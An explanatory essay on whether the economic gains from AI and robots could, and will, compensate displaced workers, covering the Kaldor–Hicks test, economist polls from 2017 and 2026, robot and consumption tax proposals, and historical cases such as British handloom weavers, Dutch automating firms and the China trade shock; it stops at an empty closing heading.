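# Could the gains from AI and robots compensate displaced workers, and will they?

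## What economists agreed on in 2017, and what they were not asked

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. It usually lowers the cost of producing something, and the saving goes to owners as profit and to customers as lower prices. Workers whose tasks are automated may lose their jobs or keep working for much less pay. Economists call them displaced workers. Robots and artificial intelligence (AI) have revived an old argument about what happens to them.

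A common reply to worries about displacement is that the gains exceed the losses, so the winners could fully compensate the losers. Whether displaced workers will actually receive any of that money depends on taxes, benefits, employers and politics. A person can therefore consistently believe that compensation is possible and that it won't happen. Several prominent economists took this position in 2017, when a research center at the University of Chicago polled a panel of them on robots and AI.

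### A test that needs no payment

The separation of the two claims dates from 1939 papers by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Many economists of the time had given up on adding one person's satisfaction to another's. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the task to taking a temperature with many thermometers, each working on a different principle. If nobody can do that sum, it is hard to see how an economist can recommend any change that hurts someone, and nearly every change does.

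A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off, so there is no need to weigh one person against another. Such changes are rare. Kaldor illustrated his alternative with the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain. The repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. In a passage quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, he argued that economists need only show that the rest of the community would still be ahead after fully compensating the landowners. Whether the landowners should actually be compensated was "a political question". Hicks similarly widened his own definition of an acceptable change to include any reorganization that allows for compensation and still shows a net advantage. Later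 economists named this test the Kaldor–Hicks criterion. It counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

Suppose a firm automates part of its business. Its owners and customers together gain $3.0 million a year, and 100 workers lose $20,000 a year each, or $2.0 million in total. Gains exceed losses by $1.0 million, so the automation passes the Kaldor–Hicks test even if the winners pay the workers nothing. It is a Pareto improvement only if the workers receive the $2.0 million, which leaves them as well off as before and the winners $1.0 million better off. If the winners pay only half of the $2.0 million, each worker is still $10,000 a year worse off.

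Critics object that when losers are not paid, the test works only if a dollar matters as much to the worker who loses it as to the owner who gains it, a comparison Kaldor and Hicks were trying to avoid. Cayford (2023) argues this at length in *The Costly Betrayal of Cost-Benefit's Promise*. *CBA Generalized* adds that the test approves forced transfers from poor to rich but not the reverse, because a poor winner could not afford to compensate a rich loser.

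Cayford goes further, holding that Kaldor and Hicks themselves thought payment essential and that later economists dropped it. Hicks's text supports only part of this. He wanted economists to consider every reform together with some measure of compensation, and to count any production lost because of the compensation. He also observed that past reforms had usually gone through without it, so that progress had accumulated "a roll of victims". But he denied that there was any ground for saying that losers should always be compensated. In a footnote, he considered the "hard-boiled" view that people ought to have allowed for such risks and so deserve nothing, and judged it probably decisive for ordinary productive changes, including inventions. Read literally, that covers workers displaced by a new machine, although Hicks did not mention them.

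The Kaldor–Hicks test also has a logical flaw, which the economist Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. When a change increases the total supply of one good and reduces the supply of another, both the change and its reversal can pass the test. Scitovsky proposed requiring that the change pass and the reversal fail. The example above avoids this problem because it counts everything in dollars at fixed prices. As The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains, adding up dollar gains and losses is generally safe only while relative prices stay the same, and a technology that changed costs across the whole economy would change many prices.

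### The votes

The Clark Center for Global Markets, at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, asks a panel of economists at leading American universities to vote on short statements. Panelists answer on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", rate their confidence, and may add a comment of a line or two. Writers on automation often group two of these polls together, but only the later one concerns compensation.

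The first statement in the Clark Center's 2014 poll, *Robots*, was that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. The second was that information technology and automation were a central reason median wages had stagnated over the previous decade. In the center's 2017 poll, *Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, one statement was that robots and AI would substantially increase the number of long-term unemployed in advanced countries if labor market institutions and job training stayed as they were. The other was that the benefits were likely to be large enough that they "could be used to compensate" badly affected workers for their lost wages. The table shows unweighted vote counts, while the center's charts weight votes by confidence.

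| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Uncertain | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014: automation has not historically reduced US employment | 34 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2014: technology is a central reason for stagnant median wages | 15 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| 2017: robots and AI will substantially raise long-term unemployment | 16 | 9 | 12 | 1 |
| 2017: benefits could compensate workers for lost wages | 33 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

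Of the 33 who accepted the compensation statement, 11 strongly agreed and 22 agreed. One of the 22, David Autor of MIT, noted that he had misread the question and meant to strongly agree. Four members of the panel did not answer.

The same 38 economists split three ways on unemployment. Angus Deaton of Princeton expected substantially more long-term unemployment and William Nordhaus of Yale strongly disagreed, yet both accepted that the gains could cover the losses. The economists therefore agreed that compensation was possible despite having different views on how many workers would need it.

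The statement is also narrow. It covers lost wages but not whatever else people get from a job, which Oliver Hart and Abhijit Banerjee raised in their comments. It also leaves out the cost of raising and paying out the money, though Robert Shimer remarked that compensating workers would reduce their employment further. Nordhaus called the question slightly weird because he could not tell where gross job losses fitted into the calculation. In the terms of the example, the panel agreed that $3.0 million in benefits would be enough to cover $2.0 million in lost wages. The center did not ask the panel whether the workers would actually be compensated.

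### The comments

The panelists' views on whether the winners will pay appear only in their written comments. Sixteen of the 38 panelists commented on the compensation statement. About 11 of those comments bear on whether the winners will pay, and no panelist predicted that they will.

Autor wrote that the losers "almost surely won't be compensated". Christopher Udry of Northwestern thought compensation very unlikely for most people who lose their jobs, and Richard Schmalensee of MIT thought it unlikely. Kenneth Judd of Stanford was pessimistic about political institutions. Anil Kashyap of Chicago doubted that the United States would do much to pursue the idea, and pointed to Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Michael Greenstone, also of Chicago, wrote that the benefits of big dislocations are not usually redistributed.

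Others were less definite. Daron Acemoglu of MIT said politics was the real constraint on redistribution, and Jonathan Levin of Stanford thought the outcome might depend more on politics than on economics. Deaton only stressed the word "could", but in his comment on the other statement he expected long-term unemployment to rise because the policies needed to prevent it would not be adopted.

These comments can't be turned into a percentage of the profession, because the commenters chose themselves. An economist who votes yes while expecting no compensation has a reason to add a caveat, while one who expects compensation has nothing to correct. The 27 or so panelists who did not address this may have been more hopeful, or may have thought it too obvious to mention. A fair reading is that at least six panelists expected little or no compensation and that nobody wrote that they expected the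 opposite. They were also forecasting what legislatures will do, which economists may know no more about than other people.

The Clark Center put the same two statements to its European panel in 2017, and 37 of the 50 members answered. According to Chicago Booth Review's *If Robots Take Our Jobs, Will They Make It Up to Us?*, a majority agreed that the benefits would probably be large enough to compensate displaced workers. Their caveats were much like the Americans'. Richard Portes of London Business School agreed but wrote that the real question was whether workers will get compensation: "Experience suggests not." Torsten Persson of Stockholm University warned that something possible in principle may not be likely in practice. Peter Neary of Oxford said that compensation rarely occurs, and that it would take income support and retraining on a Nordic scale. His Oxford colleague Kevin O'Rourke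 wrote only "Kaldor-Hicks: seriously?", a reference to the test that counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

Christian Leuz of Chicago Booth was one of the few to explain why the gains should be large enough to compensate displaced workers. He reasoned that firms generally invest in technology when they expect to profit, so the benefits should exceed the costs, though he was not sure that the transfers would follow. But a firm's profit does not by itself prove a net gain for society, because part of what the firm saves by automating is the pay its workers lose.

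An Australian poll found more dissent. The ESA National Economic Panel's *Robots, artificial intelligence and the 'future of work'* (2017) put the two statements to 33 economists, with "Australia" in place of "advanced countries". On compensation, 24 agreed, four disagreed, four were uncertain and one had no opinion. John Freebairn, who disagreed, accepted that governments could tax part of the additional income to support and retrain workers, but thought the extra funds would be limited. Lisa Cameron, who was uncertain, expected the gains to go to a small group of capital owners and doubted that governments could raise enough revenue from them. Both took "could" to mean that a real tax system would be able to deliver the compensation, which is a stricter reading than Kaldor and Hicks's.

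The Australian poll also contains the only comment in the three 2017 polls that predicts compensation. Doug McTaggart wrote that Australia typically uses its tax and transfer system to compensate the losers from technological change, and that robots would not alter this. He may have been too generous about the past, but his remark, like Neary's, suggests that whether workers get anything probably depends on what a country already has in place. That is consistent with Kashyap's doubts, which were about the United States.

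### Soundings since then

Much of the later polling has been on the prior question of what AI will do to jobs and pay. The Clark Center polled its American panel on the subject again in May 2026, and Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports the results, with votes weighted by confidence. Almost two-thirds of respondents were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over ten years; a quarter disagreed and fewer than a tenth agreed. More than half expected AI to hurt the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and nearly 70% expected it to make the returns to education much less certain. None of the three questions was about whether the gains from AI could compensate displaced workers, or whether they will.

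The statement "We Must Act Now" did not either. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed it in July 2026. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) sets out the statement's three points. AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. It could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks that include large-scale job displacement and opportunities that include major gains in living standards. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders should therefore build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it. Some of the people behind the statement came closer to the subject in the organizers' release, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, one of the organizers, said that whether AI raises living standards broadly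 or concentrates wealth depends on how people redesign political and economic systems now. The signatories did not endorse a tax, a benefit or a principle about who owes what to displaced workers, and a text that specific would probably have drawn fewer signatures.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* comes closest to the second claim. Between October 2025 and February 2026, its researchers surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The economists gave a 14% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, their median forecast for US output in 2050 was $54.7 trillion, compared with $43.7 trillion in their general forecast. They expected wealth to be divided more unequally, with the richest tenth of Americans holding 80% of it. They also expected the share of adults in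 the labor force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55%, with AI responsible for about half of the drop.

The survey had no direct question on compensating people who lose out. It covered six policies, some of which would move money or work toward displaced workers. The economists split almost evenly on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, with 37.4% in favor and 38.2% opposed. They expected it to pull people out of the labor force. Only 13.7% of the economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public. Almost half of the economists (45.9%) opposed a tax on computing power, which could raise revenue from the AI industry.

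The economists' favorite policy was retraining for unemployed people from jobs at high risk of automation, which 71.8% supported. Retraining compensates workers only indirectly, because it doesn't replace lost wages and helps only those who then find better work. The economists put the chance that the United States would enact such a program at 10%, though other forms of help might be more or less likely.

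## Are the gains large enough to make up the losses?

The claim that the gains from AI could compensate displaced workers depends on three premises. The winners must gain more than the workers lose. Someone must be able to transfer enough of the gain to the workers without losing too much of it in the process. And money must be able to make up for a lost job. The 2017 votes were mainly about the first premise, the size of the gains, which is probably the easiest to accept.

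### Whether the winners gain more than the workers lose

Per Krusell of Stockholm University gave the usual argument in a comment on the Clark Center's European poll: if a robot is profitable to employ, it is very likely more efficient. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, derive a version of this from a model in which machines can do exactly what workers do. Output is

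Y = F(K, H + M)

where K is capital such as buildings and equipment, H is the number of human workers and M is the number of machines that can replace them. Markets are competitive, and doubling every input doubles output. An additional machine then adds output worth one worker's wage. It also makes labor more plentiful, which lowers wages, and capital relatively scarcer, which raises the return on it. The two changes cancel out:

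(H + M) × (change in the wage) + K × (change in the return on capital) = 0

The owners of capital gain whatever labor loses, and the machine adds its own output. The economy as a whole gains if the machine costs less than a worker's wage, and no firm would buy it otherwise.

A firm's profit from automating is decent evidence of a net gain when displaced workers quickly find similar jobs, but poor evidence when they don't. Suppose a firm replaces 100 workers who each cost it $60,000 a year, the machine that replaces each worker costs $30,000 a year, and the workers find other jobs at $40,000. The firm gains $3.0 million a year and the workers lose $2.0 million. Society is ahead because each worker now produces $40,000 worth of something else, while each machine uses up only $30,000. If each machine cost $45,000, the firm would still save $1.5 million and would still automate, but the workers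 would lose more than it gained. If the workers found no other jobs, they would lose $6.0 million, twice what the firm would gain even with the $30,000 machines.

Even where there is a net gain, it may be small. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo separate two effects of automation on the demand for labor. The displacement effect is the work people lose when machines take over their tasks. The productivity effect is the work people gain when automation lowers costs, customers buy more, and firms need more workers for the tasks machines still can't do. The size of this second effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough for firms to adopt but not good enough to raise productivity much. Self-checkout tills and automated phone menus are common examples. In the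 running example, a machine that costs $39,000 a year is so-so automation, because the workers still lose $2.0 million and the gains are only $2.1 million.

Workers displaced by a mediocre machine can therefore be harder to compensate than those displaced by a very productive one. Estimates of AI's productivity gains differ widely. Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) put the gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years, using early studies of models that are now far out of date. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected far larger gains by 2050 if AI progresses very rapidly. Neither estimate is enough to show whether the gains could cover the losses, because that depends on the ratio between them. Acemoglu's low estimate also assumed that AI would take over few tasks, which would keep the losses small. AI will probably include both mediocre and very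 productive automation, and a government could use the gains from the most productive uses to cover the losses from the mediocre ones, if it can tax those gains.

### What it costs to move the money

Korinek and Stiglitz consider four cases, starting with an ideal one in which people could buy insurance against new technology before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators. When a machine arrived, the winners would pay the losers under their contracts. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that a complete market would have provided compensation, and that people who oppose it in the name of free markets have misunderstood how an ideal market would work. In practice, nobody sells such insurance. It is hard to write a contract about something nobody has invented yet, and once the risk is clear, the premium is already high. The natural sellers are also the innovators, who know more about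 the risk than the buyers do.

Without insurance, the government has to transfer money from the winners to the losers afterward. If it can do so at no cost, any innovation that raises output can leave everyone better off, and workers have no reason to oppose it.

If moving the money is costly, compensation may be impossible even though the gains exceed the losses. In the running example, the winners can fully compensate the workers as long as each dollar the workers receive costs the winners no more than $1.50 ($3.0 million divided by $2.0 million). With so-so automation, the limit is $1.05. The US Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-94 of 1992 gave 25 cents per dollar of revenue as a reasonable estimate of the harm that taxes do by discouraging work and investment. At $1.25 per dollar, compensation would cost the winners $2.5 million, which they could afford with gains of $3.0 million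 but not with the $2.1 million from so-so automation.

Robert Shimer cautioned in the Clark Center's American poll that compensating displaced workers would further reduce their employment, which would add to the bill. Suppose the firm's former workers receive enough to bring their incomes back to $60,000, and ten of them therefore don't take the $40,000 job. The bill rises from $2.0 million to $2.4 million, and the gains can cover it only if each dollar of compensation costs no more than $1.25, down from $1.50. With so-so automation, the bill exceeds the gains even before counting the harm from taxes. A fixed payment that workers keep when they take a new job would avoid most of this problem, but it requires the government to estimate each worker's loss in advance.

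In the last case, markets work badly, so an innovation can unavoidably leave some people worse off even if transfers cost nothing. Korinek and Stiglitz's example is farming in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Better methods drove down crop prices and farm incomes, and many farmers couldn't borrow the money to move to the cities. Farmers also bought fewer manufactured goods, which hurt city workers. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression and do not predict that AI will do the same. Still, the example of the firm whose workers find no other job shows how this could happen on a small scale.

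Korinek and Stiglitz say it is hard to know which case describes a real economy, but they lean toward thinking that compensation is feasible, because governments can change patents, competition law and public employment as well as taxes, and some combination may be cheap enough. They also doubt that taxing very large fortunes does much harm. They argue that it would hardly have affected Bill Gates's investment if he had been told in advance that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. Their standard is looser than a true Pareto improvement. They ask whether broad groups such as workers can gain overall, because a change that hurts no single person is very hard to find.

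They are more hopeful about the cost of compensating workers in the long run. If machines can do any work and people can keep building more of them, labor stops being scarce, but wages need not fall if capital grows as fast as the supply of labor. If production also requires land or another resource that nobody can make more of, the price of that resource rises, real wages fall, and the resource's owners end up with the gains. Those gains are a rent, meaning income beyond what was needed to get people to work or invest. Taxing land does not reduce the amount of land, so a government can transfer much of the rent to workers without shrinking the economy.

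Rents are hard to identify. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, give the example of rare-earth deposits, which seem to be in fixed supply, although companies will look for more if they can keep the profit. High profits at an AI company might be monopoly rents, or they might be the reward for a risky investment that most of its competitors lost money on. A heavy tax on that reward would discourage future investment.

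### The robot tax

Taxing robots looks like a simple way to make the winners pay, and Bill Gates suggested it in 2017. *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers* (Morris, 2017) quotes his reasoning that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, so a robot doing the same work should face a similar tax. According to Quartz's *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*, he wanted the tax to slow automation at least temporarily and to fund other types of employment.

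Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, replied within weeks in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (2017). He doubted that anyone could define what to tax, since boarding-pass kiosks, word processors and even vaccines also eliminate jobs. He added that innovators capture only a small part of the benefit they create, so there is as much reason to subsidize their machines as to tax them. His main objection was that taxing robots could eliminate the gains to be shared. If 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100, a high enough tax means that nobody builds them. He preferred to let output grow and protect displaced workers with other taxes and transfers.

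The European Parliament rejected the idea too, in February 2017 (Route Fifty, 2017). It soundly defeated a motion from its legal affairs committee that recommended considering a tax on robot owners to fund retraining, according to Pulse Uganda's *Don't Fight the Robots. Tax Them*.

Summers is right if the government has good enough alternatives. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy where it doesn't, because it can tax income but can't set a separate tax schedule for each occupation. Robots replace workers in routine jobs and make other workers more productive. A robot tax then helps by raising routine workers' wages relative to everyone else's. The best tax in the model is a few percent while routine workers who can no longer change occupation are still in the labor force. It falls to zero once they retire, because younger people can choose their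 work with robots in mind.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) used a different method and found a similar figure for the United States, where the best tax would be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Its formula uses estimates of how robots affect pay at different income levels and assumes that the government also has an income tax. The paper also shows that the best tax may shrink as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising.

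A robot tax of this size can be worth having, but it works mainly by changing wages slightly and would raise little money for compensation. The machines in the running example cost $3.0 million a year, so a 3.7% tax would bring in about $111,000, or less than 6% of what the workers lost.

Gates returned to the subject in August 2026, adding AI tokens, the small units of text or data that AI models process. In an essay quoted in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026), he wrote that employers pay payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually deduct the whole cost of a robot right away, so the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". A month later, he proposed an equivalent payroll tax on any unit of labor that a machine performs, according to *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (The News International,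 2026). Members of Congress have also proposed AI taxes, which are described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

The 2026 argument is better than the 2017 one because Summers's objection assumes that the tax system starts out neutral between people and machines. Korinek and Lockwood note that when firms can deduct a machine's cost early and deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it, the effective tax on the investment can be negative. The government is then subsidizing automation, including so-so automation that firms might not otherwise adopt. It could end the subsidy by slowing the deductions, without having to define what counts as a robot.

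Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected Gates's proposed tax. In *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (Pringle, 2026), he predicts that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates, because productive companies grow and hire. He is not a neutral judge, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips under such a tax.

### If wages fall toward zero

These calculations assume that most people still earn a living from work. If AI could do nearly everything more cheaply, many more people would need compensation, and the government could no longer get most of its revenue from wages. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on labor can raise, as a share of output:

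maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1 − α is the labor share, and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, labor taxes can raise at most 50% of output when the labor share is two-thirds, roughly today's level. With a labor share of 30%, the maximum is 26%, about what all US taxes together raise now, and reaching it would require a tax rate of 87%. With a labor share of 1%, the maximum is about 1%. Korinek and Lockwood add that output might grow so much that labor taxes still raised more dollars than before, but people would be comparing their transfers with a much richer economy.

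They would tax consumption first. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth, so it reaches people who live off capital without discouraging them from saving. They estimate that replacing all current US taxes would take a rate of about 37.5%. In their model, if labor disappears completely, a very high consumption tax that funds equal payments to everyone can make people's consumption nearly equal with almost no economic loss. The main harm from taxes today is that people work less, which matters little when their work produces little. Shimer's caveat matters little for the same reason. Compensation may thus do the least economic harm in the scenario workers have most reason to fear, although real consumption taxes would still face evasion and administrative costs.

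Korinek and Lockwood accept token taxes on this basis, so long as only final consumers pay them. They oppose taxing robots or computing power early on, because these are capital goods and a tax would discourage investment in them. In a shorter article in *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare a tax on computing power to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. But they allow that taxing capital can play a supporting role if consumption taxes hit practical limits, and that a tax on labor-replacing machines may steer inventors toward tools that help workers, at least until labor has lost most of its value. The shorter article discloses that Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.

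Taxes on AI capital become central only in a more distant scenario, where AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they produce, so people never consume most of it. The government then has to decide how much of this capital to take in tax each year and how much to leave to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year.

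Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School, commenting on a 2025 draft by Korinek and Lockwood, agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow (*Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, 2025). But he is less worried about taxing capital while humans remain in charge of AI, because somewhat less investment is a minor loss in a world of abundance. Most countries already tax profits and dividends, and he thinks they do so partly so that the public sees the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that Korinek and Lockwood's model leaves out. If humans are not in charge, he doubts that taxation would mean much, whereas their model assumes that a government can still collect the tax.

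### Whether money makes up for a lost job

Weinzierl also disagrees with Korinek and Lockwood about what displaced workers should receive. In their model, everyone receives an equal payment, in effect a universal basic income. He expects this to help societies adjust only to a limited extent, and suggests paying people to work instead, including at meaningful tasks that are unpaid today.

Some of the 2017 panelists had similar doubts. Abhijit Banerjee told the Clark Center that having a job matters even if it does not change a person's earnings. Oliver Hart thought monetary compensation was possible but wrote that people may lose self-esteem without a "good" job. In the European poll, Agnès Bénassy-Quéré of the Paris School of Economics agreed with the statement in theory but added that "the workers want jobs, not transfers".

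In the running example, if each displaced worker valued the old job at $10,000 a year beyond its pay, the total loss would be $3.0 million, and the whole gain would just cover it. With so-so automation, $1,000 a year would use up the gain. Some evidence suggests that the true figure is high for people who end up without work. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed working-age men in Germany and found that unemployment reduced their life satisfaction much more than the loss of income could explain. A worker who moves to another job presumably loses less.

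Korinek and Stiglitz point out that most people find meaning in retirement, so the harm of not working may come from living in a society where others have jobs. If so, it might fade as fewer people worked. But if work itself provides meaning, they argue, subsidizing jobs is better than giving people money. Korinek and Lockwood set a stricter condition, that a subsidy is justified only if work also benefits other people or if workers underestimate what it does for them, because someone who enjoys working can accept low pay and live partly on a basic income.

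Gates would go further and reserve some jobs for humans. Critics call his robot tax inefficient. He replies that they ignore the broader value of work, and that a richer society can afford a little inefficiency. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) raises the practical problems of which jobs would qualify and who would decide.

How inefficient it is to protect jobs depends on how much the machine saves. If a machine would save the firm in the example $30,000 per worker, the firm would need a subsidy of that size to keep each worker, although $20,000 would replace the worker's lost pay. With so-so automation, the subsidy would be $21,000, only $1,000 more than the lost pay. Protecting jobs is therefore an expensive way to help workers when the machine saves a lot, but it may well be the better way when the machine is barely worth buying.

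## What displaced workers received in the past

When the Clark Center asked European economists in 2017 about compensating displaced workers, Richard Portes based his doubts on past experience. Checking that experience is easier with a clear definition of compensation. A displaced worker can recover a loss through a payment tied to it, such as a buyout, or through general benefits, such as unemployment insurance, that are paid whatever caused the job loss. The worker may also find a new job that pays as well as the old one, or benefit from lower prices.

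Payments and benefits are actual compensation in the strict sense, because other people bear the cost. New jobs and cheaper goods can also make up for a loss, without anyone deciding to pay. But cheaper goods rarely offset much of a displaced worker's loss, because the savings are spread across everyone while the losses fall on a few people. A worker whose pay falls from $60,000 to $40,000, as in the running example, would need all prices to fall by a third to buy as much as before.

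### British weavers and the long wait for higher wages

In the early nineteenth century, about 240,000 people in Britain wove cotton cloth on handlooms, mostly at home. The economic historian George Wood estimated that their average earnings fell from about 20 shillings a week in 1806 to about 8 in 1820. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, so they can't explain all of this fall. Newcomers had also crowded into handloom weaving, which was easy to learn. By 1833 Britain had about 100,000 power looms, and handloom earnings never recovered.

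The weavers repeatedly asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage, and Parliament refused. A royal commission concluded in 1841 that the government could do little for them and that they should leave the trade. They could apply for poor relief, as other poor people could, but Parliament had made it harder to get in 1834. They could also buy cheaper cloth, but the fall in cloth prices had ruined their pay.

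Other workers did better than the weavers but still waited a long time to share in the gains. Allen reports in *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* that output per worker in Britain rose 37% between 1800 and 1840 and the profit rate doubled, while real wages stagnated. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen finds that real wages began to keep up with productivity only after the middle of the century. A weaver who was 20 in 1800 was 60 by 1840, so any compensation through better jobs went largely to the next generation.

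Economists disagree about why wages eventually rose. Allen argues that the new technology needed a lot of capital, which was scarce, so profits rose. Owners reinvested those profits, and once there was enough capital, wages grew with output. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Power and Progress* (2023), argue that this wage growth was not automatic. In their account, early textile machinery mainly replaced workers, whereas railways and later industries also created new tasks for them. Workers also gained bargaining power through trade unions, which Parliament fully legalized in 1871, and through the vote, which it extended in 1867 and 1884.

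Wages started to catch up before most working men could vote, which fits Allen's explanation better. But workers had organized and won some factory laws before then, so the timing does not establish which explanation is right. If Allen is right, wages would have risen anyway as capital accumulated, but they could have stayed low for much longer if Acemoglu and Johnson are right.

Writing before *Power and Progress*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputed the premise that owners had taken a much larger share. He found that labor's share of national income changed little. Wages roughly kept pace with productivity when adjusted for the prices of what workers produced, but not when adjusted for the prices of what they bought. He also found that modest technical progress held back both wages and productivity. On this view, the weavers lost just as much, but early industrial Britain had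 a smaller surplus to share than the story of rich mill owners and poor workers suggests, and its problem was closer to so-so automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much.

### Dutch firms that automate

The most direct evidence on compensation for automation comes from the Netherlands. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) linked a survey of 35,567 firms to records of individual workers' pay and benefits between 2000 and 2016. The survey asked how much firms spent on outside automation services, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. Firms tend to buy these in bursts. Bessen and colleagues counted an automation event when the share of a firm's costs spent on these services was at least three times its usual level.

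Bessen and colleagues followed people who had worked at a firm for at least three years before its automation event. They compared these workers with others, matched by industry, year and previous earnings, whose firms would have their own automation event at least five years later. Workers at firms that never automate would be a poor comparison, because automating firms tend to grow faster anyway. Whatever the first group lost relative to the second is probably due to automation. The result changed little when the researchers excluded firms that had merged, split or restructured around the same time.

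Over five years, the average worker lost about 10% of one year's earnings, or €4,000. The published version, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (2025), puts the loss at 9%. Workers' daily pay did not clearly fall, so the loss came mostly from time out of work. Unemployment, disability and welfare benefits rose by about €600 in total, which replaced 15% of the lost earnings.

The €4,000 is an average for everyone who worked at the firm before it automated, including those who stayed. The people who left because of automation must have lost much more. In *Automation* (2020), a guide for policymakers that uses a slightly earlier version of the results, Bessen and colleagues estimate that workers lost 11% of a year's earnings on average, and that automation led fewer than 13% of them to leave over five years. If those who left bore the whole loss, they lost an average of more than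 80% of a year's pay.

Benefits replaced surprisingly little. Dutch unemployment insurance paid 75% of previous wages for two months and then 70%, up to a ceiling, and eligible workers could receive it for as long as 38 months. One possible reason is that many workers resigned and so could not claim, but the records do not distinguish resignations from layoffs. Some workers also retired early and a few became self-employed, and the 15% does not include pensions or income from self-employment.

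Most of those who left eventually found work, typically at firms that paid about as well as the old ones. In the Dutch case, then, workers got some compensation from general benefits and recovered a fair amount through new jobs. The case can't show what they gained from cheaper goods, because the comparison group paid the same prices.

Bessen and colleagues found no similar losses when firms invested heavily in computers. It is hard to know whether AI will resemble computers or earlier automation more. The data end in 2016, before firms could buy AI systems that do much of an office worker's job.

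### American towns that competed with Chinese imports

Chinese imports displaced many American factory workers in the 1990s and 2000s. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared 722 local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. Places that made furniture or toys faced more Chinese competition than places that made goods China did not export. Changes in American demand could also have raised imports, so Autor and colleagues used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase caused by changes in China.

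The table shows what happened to annual incomes in a local area for each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker.

| Source of income | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries, per working-age adult | −$549 |
| All government transfers, per resident | +$58 |
| of which medical benefits | +$18 |
| of which Social Security retirement benefits | +$10 |
| of which disability insurance | +$8 |
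| of which federal income assistance | +$7 |
| of which education and training aid | +$4 |
| of which unemployment benefits | +$3 |
| of which Trade Adjustment Assistance | +$0.23 |

The $58 is per resident, including children and retired people. If about two-thirds of residents are of working age, that is roughly $87 per working-age adult, or 16% of the lost pay. This share is close to the Dutch figure, although the American one covers everyone in the area and includes medical care. The estimates for some of the smaller items, including the 23 cents, are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

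Disability insurance did far more for displaced workers than the program designed for people who lose their jobs to trade. Autor and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of those who lost employment went onto disability insurance. Most people who receive it stay on it until they retire or die, so this compensation usually comes with leaving the labor force for good.

The size of the job losses is disputed. One reanalysis, described in a critique published by the think tank AEI, separated the two decades and found a 21% smaller effect during the main import surge. Another found a larger effect per dollar of imports but less variation in imports between places, which also implies fewer lost jobs. These corrections matter less for compensation, because a smaller shock would probably have led to smaller transfers too.

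New jobs did not make up for the losses either. Autor and colleagues found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that employment and income per person were still lower in the places most exposed to Chinese imports in 2019, nearly a decade after the import surge had leveled off. Even with generous estimates of what consumers saved on cheaper goods, average real incomes appear to have fallen in a substantial fraction of local areas.

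### Trade Adjustment Assistance

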